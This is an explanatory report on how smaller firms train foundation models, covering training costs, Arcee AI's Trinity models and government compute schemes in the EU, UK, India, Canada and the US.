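# Helping Small and Medium Enterprises Train Their Own Foundation Models: Computing Power, Competition and Safety

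## What it means for a smaller firm to train a foundation model

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a very broad body of data and that firms can then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The EU's AI Act calls this a "general-purpose AI model", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act explains that such a model must show significant generality and perform a wide range of tasks competently. One model can draft a contract, translate it and write the software that files it, so most businesses that want AI rent access to somebody else's model or download one. A small number of firms outside the leading laboratories train their own. Governments in the EU, the UK, India, Canada and elsewhere now help them with free or cheap computing time, funding and lighter rules.

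### How developers build a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers start with random weights and improve them through training. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. The result is a base model, which has picked up grammar, facts and programming languages but tends to continue a user's text when the user wanted an answer. For leading models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of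 the science for governments. The resources to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs far less. Developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers or a large collection of radiological images, which adjusts its weights to fit that material. In a variant called distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

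In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from example answers. Human raters or an automatic check score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When software can check the result, as with maths answers or code, developers can repeat this process many times with little human labour. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this later stage of training, and from using more computing power when the model runs, rather than from model size alone. This helps smaller firms because they can do the later training on someone else's base model.

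They need an open-weight model for this, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can tune it only as far as the developer allows.

### Why chips are the scarce input

Developers measure the computing power, or compute, behind a model in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and the compute of a training run is the total count. They rent it in GPU-hours: one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for one hour. A conversion that the research institute Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates links the two:

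GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of the chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and it falls well short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used in the industry, peaks at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission regards as typical for a model of one billion parameters, needs about 70,000 GPU-hours, or 64 H100s for a month and a half.

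Data and skilled people matter too. *Supercomputers and GenAI for SMEs*, a presentation for Danish businesses, lists data first among the things training needs, ahead of compute and talent. A small team can buy in data work and read other laboratories' published methods, but it also needs chips to be free at the right moment. Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up of only 30 people according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*, bought in data work and read published methods when it moved into pre-training in 2025. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in an interview with Interconnects, *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, that finding a large enough cluster took quite a while, and that the rest of the timetable became clear once the company knew when it would get one.

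Small buyers compete for chips with very large ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents for each of five leading developers at the end of 2025. Cloud companies have tightened their terms as a result. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times, cites a figure from the data and consulting firm SemiAnalysis that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year. It also reports that providers now want multi-year commitments, often with as much as 30 per cent upfront. Those terms suit a company that keeps its chips busy for years, but a smaller developer's training run may last two months. One start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months could not find a suitable contract, and its accelerator,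 Y Combinator, responded by setting up a cluster for its own companies. In India, customers who renew one-year H100 contracts face increases of 50 to 70 per cent, according to a cloud executive quoted in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

In early December 2026, brokers told The Information that some AI companies had committed to more servers than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Brokers' impressions are thin evidence that the market for computing power has loosened, though resold capacity on short terms would suit smaller developers.

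### Four levels of ambition

"Training a model" can mean any of four undertakings with very different bills.

The cheapest option is to fine-tune an existing model, which may take only a handful of chips. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on foundation models from eight conferences and found that they used a median of four GPUs; only the studies of pre-training reported significantly more. This figure gives only the order of magnitude, because only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, and where the researchers could compare a paper with its first author's account, nearly half of the authors had used more chips than they had published. Commercial work takes somewhat more. Arcee used 64 H100s in its earlier business of tuning other people's models for customers. As an example of fine-tuning,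 Larsen and Wollbrink cite the coding tool Cursor, whose makers took an open Chinese model and applied reinforcement learning with their own coding data.

A firm can also take an open base model and continue its pre-training on a large body of new text, such as text in Danish or on patent law, before fine-tuning it. This takes a fraction of the original compute and can add knowledge that a few thousand fine-tuning examples cannot, though the model may lose some of its older skills. The best starting point is a version of the model that has seen no fine-tuning data and has not gone through the final lowering of the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. Not every developer publishes such a version, but Arcee does.

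Training a modest model from scratch means starting from random weights and paying for all of the pre-training, usually for a model with billions rather than hundreds of billions of parameters. Arcee's first such model had 4.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens. Its later Trinity Mini is a mixture-of-experts model, which costs less to train because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Trinity Mini has 26 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Training it took about 45 days on 512 GPUs, or about 550,000 GPU-hours. The company's largest model, with around 400 billion parameters, falls between this level and the frontier.

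Frontier-scale training uses roughly as much compute as training the most capable current models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and newer models may well have taken more. Grok 4's run used about 5,000 times as much compute as the one-billion-parameter run above, and would take a cluster of 2,048 H100s almost twenty years at the same 40 per cent utilisation. Frontier training compute has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

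Most government policy for small firms covers none of the four levels. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a G7 document that Canada's industry ministry (ISED) publishes, deals with how companies adopt AI tools and build them into their work. Grants of time on public computers mainly serve firms that adapt an existing model, though the larger grants are enough to train a modest model from scratch. Larsen and Wollbrink, for instance, point Danish companies to EuroHPC, the EU's programme of shared supercomputers, for reinforcement learning on an open model. Governments that run competitions to choose a few developers want new models trained from scratch, some of them close to the frontier. Publicly funded open models cut the cost of fine-tuning and continued pre-training by supplying the starting point. The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models near the frontier and places few on firms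 that only fine-tune.

### Why "SME" is an awkward label

Much of this support is for small and medium enterprises, or SMEs. The European Commission's *SME definition* covers firms with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, and a micro firm has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A company in a larger group may have to include the group's figures. The Commission is introducing a category of "small mid-caps" for companies that have outgrown the definition, so that they do not lose every advantage at once.

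The SME definition does not include compute or capital raised. With 30 staff, Arcee would be a small firm by headcount, but it spent about $20 million in six months on four models, counting chips, salaries, data and storage. That was roughly half of all the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder. A firm has to pass only one of the two financial tests, so a start-up with little revenue can qualify as an SME even with hundreds of millions of euros of investors' money in the bank. A software company with 300 staff is too large to qualify, even if it has no AI budget.

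SMEs make up 99 per cent of businesses in the EU, and hardly any of them resemble Arcee. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 SMEs in 12 countries and found that most used off-the-shelf AI products. Of the 61 per cent that used any AI, 76 per cent were "novices" with basic tools for isolated tasks, and 3.6 per cent were "champions" that had built AI into the whole organisation, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report*. These figures probably overstate AI use in the average firm, because the sample was not representative and the OECD's separate database of business technology use put AI adoption in 2025 at 17 per cent of small firms and 30 per cent of medium-sized ones. For questions about who trains models, "smaller developer" is a more useful term than "SME". It means any firm that trains models without the budget or chips of the leading laboratories,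 whether or not it is legally an SME.

### Reasons to train, and reasons to adapt

Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* explains why the company stopped relying on other people's base models. On some demanding tasks, further tuning brought smaller and smaller gains, and the remaining failures pointed to abilities the base model lacked. Business customers had also begun to ask where the base model came from, what data it was trained on and which licence governed it. A firm that tunes a model of unknown origin cannot answer these questions well. Arcee also expects products to keep learning from their users, which requires control of the weights and the training process.

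Arcee sells models, so the manifesto is partly an advertisement, and not all of its reasons support pre-training from scratch. Continued pre-training can fill some gaps in a base model. Downloaded weights also give a firm considerable independence, because nobody can take back a copy that runs on the firm's own machines, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise the price or withdraw it. But an open-weight model gives the firm no say over the original training data and no assurance that the next version will be open too. Arcee's argument is strongest on data provenance, because tuning cannot change what data a model was first trained on.

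Language is another common motive. Current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a large developer may have little commercial reason to fix this for a small market. Here too, continued pre-training is often the cheaper solution. In some specialised domains, though, there may be no suitable model to adapt. A general language model is a poor starting point for a firm that works with protein structures or satellite measurements, and a model for such data can be fairly small.

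For most companies, training a foundation model does not make financial sense. In their slide on pre-training, Larsen and Wollbrink write, "you will probably not do this". They see a business case for any kind of training, including fine-tuning, only if a firm can run the finished model and either handles hundreds of thousands of requests a month or is legally required to train. In their example, a million requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, cost about $22,000. At that price, Arcee's $20 million would have paid for about 900 million requests.

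A model can also become outdated while its developer is still building it. Arcee chose the open Chinese model GLM-4.5 as its point of comparison about six months before its own release, and in that time GLM-4.5's makers improved on it twice with further post-training. A firm that fine-tunes can switch to the better base model, but a firm that pre-trains has already spent the money and may not be able to afford another attempt if the run fails. As Arcee put it, "We don't have infinite retries". Larsen and Wollbrink advise companies to specialise a strong open model for one line of business, preferably on high-volume, low-stakes work that involves a lot of reading and writing.

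If few SMEs need a model of their own, governments need another reason to help smaller developers train one, and the usual reason is competition. Whether lower barriers increase competition depends on what the new entrants can build and whether they survive after public funding ends. If more firms do train capable models, regulators must also decide what their oversight should cover, since rules for a handful of very large laboratories may miss dozens of small developers or burden them out of proportion to the risk.

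## What a training run costs and why the cost keeps rising

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost them, so most available figures are outside estimates or a company's own round number. Either can mislead, because "the cost of a model" may mean only the chips for the last run or the whole project, including staff, data and failed attempts. A public grant that pays for one run may therefore cover only a small part of what a new developer needs.

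### The cost equation

Epoch AI's estimates start from the amount of arithmetic in a run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert it into dollars like this:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The terms before the price are the GPU-hours formula from the previous section. The FLOP figure is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, which outsiders can often work out from the model's size and the number of training tokens.

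Peak speed is the chip's maximum under ideal conditions. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the peak of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but weaker memory and slower links to other chips. The 9.89 × 10^14 figure applies to arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. On less precise 8-bit numbers, the chip reaches 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so a developer that manages to train at that precision could in principle save about a third of the cost.

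Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 in pre-training and in fine-tuning on example answers. This is below the 0.40 in the earlier example because the H800 has weaker memory and links. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, 0.05 to 0.20 in the main text and less in the appendix, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle more often. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Their calculations treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they also allow for values outside it.

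A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.2 million at the favourable ends of both ranges (35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 an hour) and about $5.6 million at the unfavourable ends (15 per cent and $3.00). A run of 10^23 FLOP costs $120,000 to $560,000, and a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, costs $12 million to $56 million. The estimate can therefore be off by a factor of almost five even when the FLOP count is exact. Engineering skill accounts for a large part of the spread, because a team that raises utilisation from 15 to 35 per cent cuts its bill by more than half, slightly more than it would save by paying $1.50 an hour instead of $3.00.

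### What Arcee paid for Trinity Large

Arcee's largest model, Trinity Large, is a good test of the equation because the company has disclosed so much about it. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and a pre-training run on 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out the correction to the weights takes about twice as much again. So:

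13 × 10^9 active parameters × 17 × 10^12 tokens × 6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If every token had used all 400 billion parameters, the run would have needed about thirty times as much.

The run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. That is about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged about 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the B300 is twice as fast as the previous generation, as VentureBeat reports, utilisation was only about 11 per cent, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the arithmetic, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But the chips were new, and much of the software did not yet support them properly. Arcee also gave up 8-bit arithmetic in part of the model to keep training stable. Lucas Atkins told Interconnects that the team knew it was not getting full performance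 from the hardware. Very sparse models like Trinity Large also tend to make chips spend more of their time moving data, so a low FLOP count saves less money than one might expect.

At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, 1.6 million GPU-hours cost $2.4 million to $4.9 million. Those hourly prices are for older chips, and a B300 probably rents for more. At double the price, the run would have cost roughly $5 million to $10 million.

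Reports differ on what Arcee's $20 million paid for. VentureBeat calls it the price of "a single 33-day training run", and The Decoder links it to the version of the model that Arcee released in April 2026. According to Arcee's own January announcement, quoted by Interconnects, and Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, the money covered four models and all the costs around them. Arcee's account is also more plausible because, if the one run had cost $20 million, Arcee would have paid more than $12 per GPU-hour, four times the top of Epoch AI's range.

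Accounts of how much of its money Arcee staked also vary, from nearly half to 65 or 70 per cent, but they are consistent with a stake of about $20 million. That is about two-thirds of the $30 million the company had in the bank when it decided to build its own models, and a little over 40 per cent of the just under $50 million it had raised in all.

The rest of the money covered costs that a single-run estimate leaves out. Besides Trinity Mini, Arcee trained an even smaller model, Trinity Nano, for about 30 days on the same number of chips. The two runs took about 920,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million at Epoch AI's prices. Arcee made these models partly to test its data, software and design before using them for the large one. Thirteen people worked on the models every day. A partner company, DatologyAI, prepared the training data and generated more than 8 trillion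 tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rewriting good web pages in other forms.

False starts also cost money. A mixture-of-experts model divides its work among sub-networks called experts, and Trinity Large has 256 of them, with four active per token. In the first attempts, training went well for about a trillion tokens, but then a few experts took on more and more of the work, others dropped out of use, and the model stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues tried several fixes one at a time, but each helped only briefly. They then made six changes at once, which solved the problem, but they didn't have time to find out which changes mattered. Atkins estimated that the trouble lasted for about the first ten days. Ten days on 2,048 chips is about 490,000 GPU-hours, almost as much as the whole training of Trinity Mini.

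The $20 million excludes at least two costs. Arcee largely stopped its paid customer work to free its researchers. It also used most of its cluster time for pre-training, which left little for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a usable product. It released the January version as a "Preview" and did the further training for the April version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, after it had added up its costs.

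That further training made a large difference. Sirovatka and colleagues found that the base model was competitive with its target, the base version of GLM-4.5, which has about 2.5 times as many active parameters. The table compares the two later versions with Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest closed models. The Preview scores come from Sirovatka and colleagues, and the others come from The Decoder and VentureBeat, which draw on Arcee's published results.

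| Test | Trinity Large Preview (January 2026) | Trinity-Large-Thinking (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 63.3 | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions across many subjects) | 75.3 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.4 | 96.3 | not given |
| PinchBench (tasks for AI agents) | not given | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | not given | 63.2 | 75.6 |

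Trinity came close to Opus on agent tasks but was well behind on science and coding. Among open models, it matched China's Kimi K2.5 on AIME but scored lower on GPQA Diamond than two much smaller American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (80.1) and Google's Gemma 4 (84.3). A company of 30 people had spent $20 million and some months of extra work to build a respectable model that was not a leader, even among open models.

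### Why the final run is the smaller part

Before a developer starts the run that produces a named model, it tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of developers' spending on computing goes to this earlier work. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6 per cent. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on such computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu put the share of final runs at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. For each dollar spent on final runs, the three companies spent between about four and ten dollars on research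 and development computing, including the final runs themselves.

The researchers matched each company's spending over twelve months with the models it released in a window one quarter later, because firms pay for development some months before a model's release. They then applied the cost equation to each model. Since nobody knows the exact utilisation, price or, for some models, FLOP count, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. In each round they used the same utilisation and price for every model, because they judged that these depend mostly on the market and the period.

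The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent (90 per cent interval 6.4 to 23.5). This is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also subtract the cost of the research behind Hailuo. The Z.ai figure may be too high, because the company disclosed only what it paid outside providers, not the cost of its own machines. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, well-tuned run, so the final runs' share of the computation was probably larger.

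A company behind the frontier should in theory need less exploration, because it can learn from others what works. Denain and Wu found only weak support for this. The final training run took a larger share of computing at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but about the same share at Z.ai. Arcee provides another, rougher comparison. If the run for Trinity Large cost $5 million to $10 million, it took a quarter to a half of the whole budget, including salaries and data, and so an even larger share of the computing budget. Arcee chose methods that others had already proved. It used Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the weights, after the developers of China's Kimi model had trained with it at large scale, and it adapted a DeepSeek technique for balancing the load between experts. Atkins said the team looked for papers with convincing tests or from laboratories with a good record. It skipped two other promising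 techniques because it was already trying so many new things.

This is a cheap way to develop a model, but it is fragile because it relies on other laboratories continuing to publish their methods. The ratios suggest that a government grant of computing time equal to one training run will be enough only for a developer that already has a tested recipe. A developer that still has to find one may need several times as much.

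### How fast a fixed budget falls behind

Frontier models cost more to train every year because developers' use of computing power is growing faster than its price is falling. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by only 49 per cent a year since 2023. Developers have made up the difference by spending more, and the cost of a frontier run has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and that higher spending explains most of that growth.

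A developer with a fixed budget can buy 1.49 times as much compute each year, while compute at the frontier grows fivefold. The gap between them, measured as a ratio, therefore multiplies by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, each year. The table shows this gap over three years for any fixed budget. Its last column gives the budget needed to keep the gap constant, starting from $20 million.

| Year | Compute of a frontier run (year 0 = 1) | Compute the fixed budget buys (year 0 = 1) | Growth of the gap | Budget needed to keep pace |
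|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $20 million |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | $67 million |
| 2 | 25 | 2.2 | 11 | $225 million |
| 3 | 125 | 3.3 | 38 | $760 million |

Even the figures in the last column would only keep a developer from falling further behind. Arcee's Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, so Arcee started out with a roughly 380-fold gap in training compute.

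The figure of 3.4 is a central estimate. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold yearly growth in frontier compute, which means a fixed budget would fall behind by between 2.7 and 4.0 times a year. Growth could also slow. Part of it comes from longer training runs, whose duration has increased 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. Frontier developers may reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, a fixed budget would fall behind by about 2.4 times a year. Developers could instead use more chips at once, and Epoch AI expects the overall trends to last until 2030.

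For a small firm that rents its chips, the calculation is probably too optimistic. The 49 per cent is the improvement in what chip buyers get for their money, and it has been uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. A renter gains only if the cloud company passes the improvement on. SemiAnalysis found that the rental price of an H100 rose by 60 per cent in a year. At that rate, a firm that stays with the chip gets less compute for its money and falls behind by a factor of eight in that year. Moving to newer chips would recover some of the loss, provided that the firm can get them on a short contract.

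Company accounts, like the estimates, show spending rising. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, but research accounts for the larger part. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's filing that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. Arcee's $20 million would have covered about 15 hours of that spending.

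Arcee has responded by raising more money. By early 2026 it was seeking more than $200 million from investors to train a model with over a trillion parameters, according to Forbes' *Najbolji otvoreni AI modeli dolaze iz Kine. Ovaj startup želi to promijeniti*. In September it closed a round that valued it at more than $1 billion and brought in at least $150 million, according to a source Dina cites. The money has to pay for the whole company, but as a budget it would fall between the table's figures for the first and second years. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that many venture funds turned Arcee down, some because they already held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

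### The falling cost of a given capability

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability is falling. Cheaper chips alone cut it by about a third a year, and better methods and data cut it much further. If the fivefold trend is extended backwards from Grok 4, frontier runs used as much compute as Trinity Large in about late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. No model trained with that much compute at the time could do what Trinity Large does.

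Cost comparisons between recent models suggest the same, though less clearly. Arcee considers Trinity Large comparable to the largest version of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Forbes cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Innovation Endeavors that Llama 4 cost more than $300 million to train, fifteen times Arcee's entire budget. That figure is only an investor's estimate, however, and Llama 4 was poorly received, which makes it easier to match. Forbes also mentions that China's DeepSeek put the training cost of its R1 model at $294,000. That sum covers only the reinforcement learning DeepSeek applied to a base model it had already paid for, so it is almost no guide to the cost of training a model from scratch.

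The price of using a model has fallen fastest. For a fixed level of performance, Epoch AI finds declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These customer prices reflect competition and more efficient software for running models as well as cheaper training. But they also limit what a small developer can charge for a model that was impressive a year ago.

Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending at the frontier is exploration, a competitor can learn the results from published papers, rumours or training on the leading models' outputs, and repeat them for a fraction of the price. But these savings are open to every follower, including well-funded ones. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from China's Alibaba with only 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which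 combines several tests into one number. That was one point behind two Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The parameter count is a poor guide to the cost of training here, because a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters for every token does twice as much arithmetic per token as Trinity Large. However, a firm can get this level of ability from a model that is much easier to run.

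Trinity-Large-Thinking scores 11 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI*. Artificial Analysis revises its tests from time to time, and Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026) recorded 31.9 for the same model in May, so the 11 and the 52 may not be on the same scale. Even with the older, higher score, Trinity was 20 points behind a far smaller model within months of its release.

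A fixed grant of computing time can thus train a better model every year, but one that is further behind the frontier. Such a grant may be enough for a developer whose users need a set standard of performance, such as reliable legal drafting in Danish. A developer selling a general-purpose model in competition with this year's releases needs a budget that grows about as fast as its competitors' budgets.

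## Free and subsidised computing time from governments

Governments mainly help smaller developers get computing time by letting them use state-owned supercomputers or by paying part of their bill at a commercial cloud provider. Davies and Vipra (2025) call both "public compute" in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and found that most existing schemes mainly serve researchers, because they grew out of state supercomputing for science. Companies can now apply too, for between a few thousand and more than two million GPU-hours.

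### How an allocation works in the EU

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body run by the Commission and more than 35 countries, is responsible for the EU's shared supercomputers. It has named 19 sites AI Factories, according to its *AI Factories Update* (2026). Each has, or will have, a supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help users with data, software and training. Thirteen "antennas" give countries remote access to a factory elsewhere.

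Only companies can use the industrial track. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's guidance lists eligible countries well beyond the EU, including the UK, Türkiye, Ukraine and Israel. Computing time is free for SMEs and start-ups that work on AI. Other industrial users can pay for what they use, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland.

The firm then chooses one of three access modes. The Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* gives their sizes as of late 2025:

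| Mode | GPU-hours | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (newcomers) | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane (firms that know supercomputers) | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

The start-up that could not find a contract for 120 GPUs over two months would need about 175,000 GPU-hours, so in Europe it would have to apply for Large Scale access.

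Reviewers of Playground and Fast Lane applications check only that the firm is eligible and the project technically feasible. Playground applications are handled on a first-come, first-served basis (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). For Large Scale, a panel called the industry innovation group also scores each proposal on innovation and impact. Large Scale has two cut-off dates a month, so a firm will probably wait about a month at most. Peer review for the traditional scientific routes takes much longer, at four months for "regular" access and six for "extreme scale".

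A grant gives a firm a credit of hours on one machine but does not reserve chips for it. On most supercomputers, users submit jobs to a scheduler, which starts each one when enough chips are free. A long training run therefore has to save its progress regularly and resume in the next slot. The number of chips a firm can use at once matters as much as its total hours. If a firm spreads the largest Large Scale grant evenly over a year, it has about 275 chips at any time. To use the grant up in three months, it would need about 1,100 chips, a quarter of the 4,480 Nvidia Hopper chips (the H100's generation) in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5. Few shared machines can give one start-up that many chips for long.

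Playground users get guidance from the host site, and Fast Lane users get expert support from the AI factory they choose, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Afterwards, the firm must write a report, acknowledge the computing time in any related publications and contribute to events that publicise the results. These general duties do not cover the safety of the resulting model.

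### Schemes in the UK, India, Canada and the US

Britain gives large grants of computing time to a small number of firms. Its Sovereign AI unit, a £500 million programme that invests in start-ups, also offers them time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national group of AI supercomputers that includes Isambard and Dawn. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* caps this time at 1 million GPU-hours per start-up. Applicants must do substantive AI research and development in the UK and work in a priority area, such as new kinds of models, health or scientific discovery. The unit then judges how much the work matters to UK capability, whether the company can grow, how good the research is and whether the work needs so much compute. Companies that pass go through due diligence and are expected to comply with UK law, including copyright law.

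The hours are free, but some recipients must give the government a right of first refusal on future investments, meaning the first chance to buy in, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

India subsidises time on commercial providers' chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth more than ₹100 billion, start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and public agencies apply through a portal, and larger requests get extra review. Singh reported in *India's AI compute race* (Business Standard) that more than 38,000 GPUs are available at around ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. That is about half the lowest price in Epoch AI's range. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions told Singh that the programme's vouchers typically cover 40 to 60 per cent of computing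 costs.

In August 2026 the Indian government told parliament that it had approved 237 projects for 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average is about 39,000 hours per project, which costs ₹2.6 million (under $30,000) at ₹65 an hour. The government separately selected 20 proposals for new foundation models, whose developers compete for much larger support.

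Canada's fund pays part of the cost of computing and is open only to SMEs. *AI Compute Access Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes projects with computing budgets from six figures to several million dollars. Companies apply when the government opens a call, and they must show that their project has commercial potential. The subsidy covers cloud services and specialist AI infrastructure, so a firm can keep using the kind of supplier it already knows.

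The main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), does little for companies that want to train models. In this pilot, the US government and 26 corporate and non-profit partners offer time on federal supercomputers and donated cloud credits. Small businesses can apply, but *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes NAIRR as mainly serving researchers and puts its total capacity at about 5,000 H100s. The article also discusses CalCompute, California's proposed public cluster for researchers and start-ups. The bill behind it, SB 53, gave no specifics and only set up a commission to study the idea, so CalCompute had no computing time to allocate. Nagar and Eaves suggest that American start-ups may manage without such programmes, since they have access to much more private finance than universities do.

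### What the hours amount to

The cost equation can be rearranged to estimate how much training compute a grant provides. The table below gives these estimates for H100-class chips, using Epoch AI's ranges for utilisation (15 to 35 per cent) and price ($1.50 to $3.00 an hour), and compares each grant with Arcee's training run for Trinity Large (about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP). Canada's fund awards money, so its row uses a computing budget of US$1 million as an example.

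| Grant | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of Trinity Large's run | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Playground | 5,000 | 3 to 6 × 10^21 | 0.2 to 0.5% | $7,500 to $15,000 |
| India, average project | 39,000 | 2 to 5 × 10^22 | 2 to 4% | $59,000 to $118,000 |
| EU Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 3 to 6 × 10^22 | 2 to 5% | $75,000 to $150,000 |
| Canada, $1 million budget | 330,000 to 670,000 | 2 to 8 × 10^23 | 14 to 64% | $1 million |
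| UK, maximum | 1 million | 5 to 12 × 10^23 | 41 to 96% | $1.5 million to $3 million |
| EU Large Scale, maximum | 2.4 million | 1.3 to 3 × 10^24 | 100 to 230% | $3.6 million to $7.2 million |

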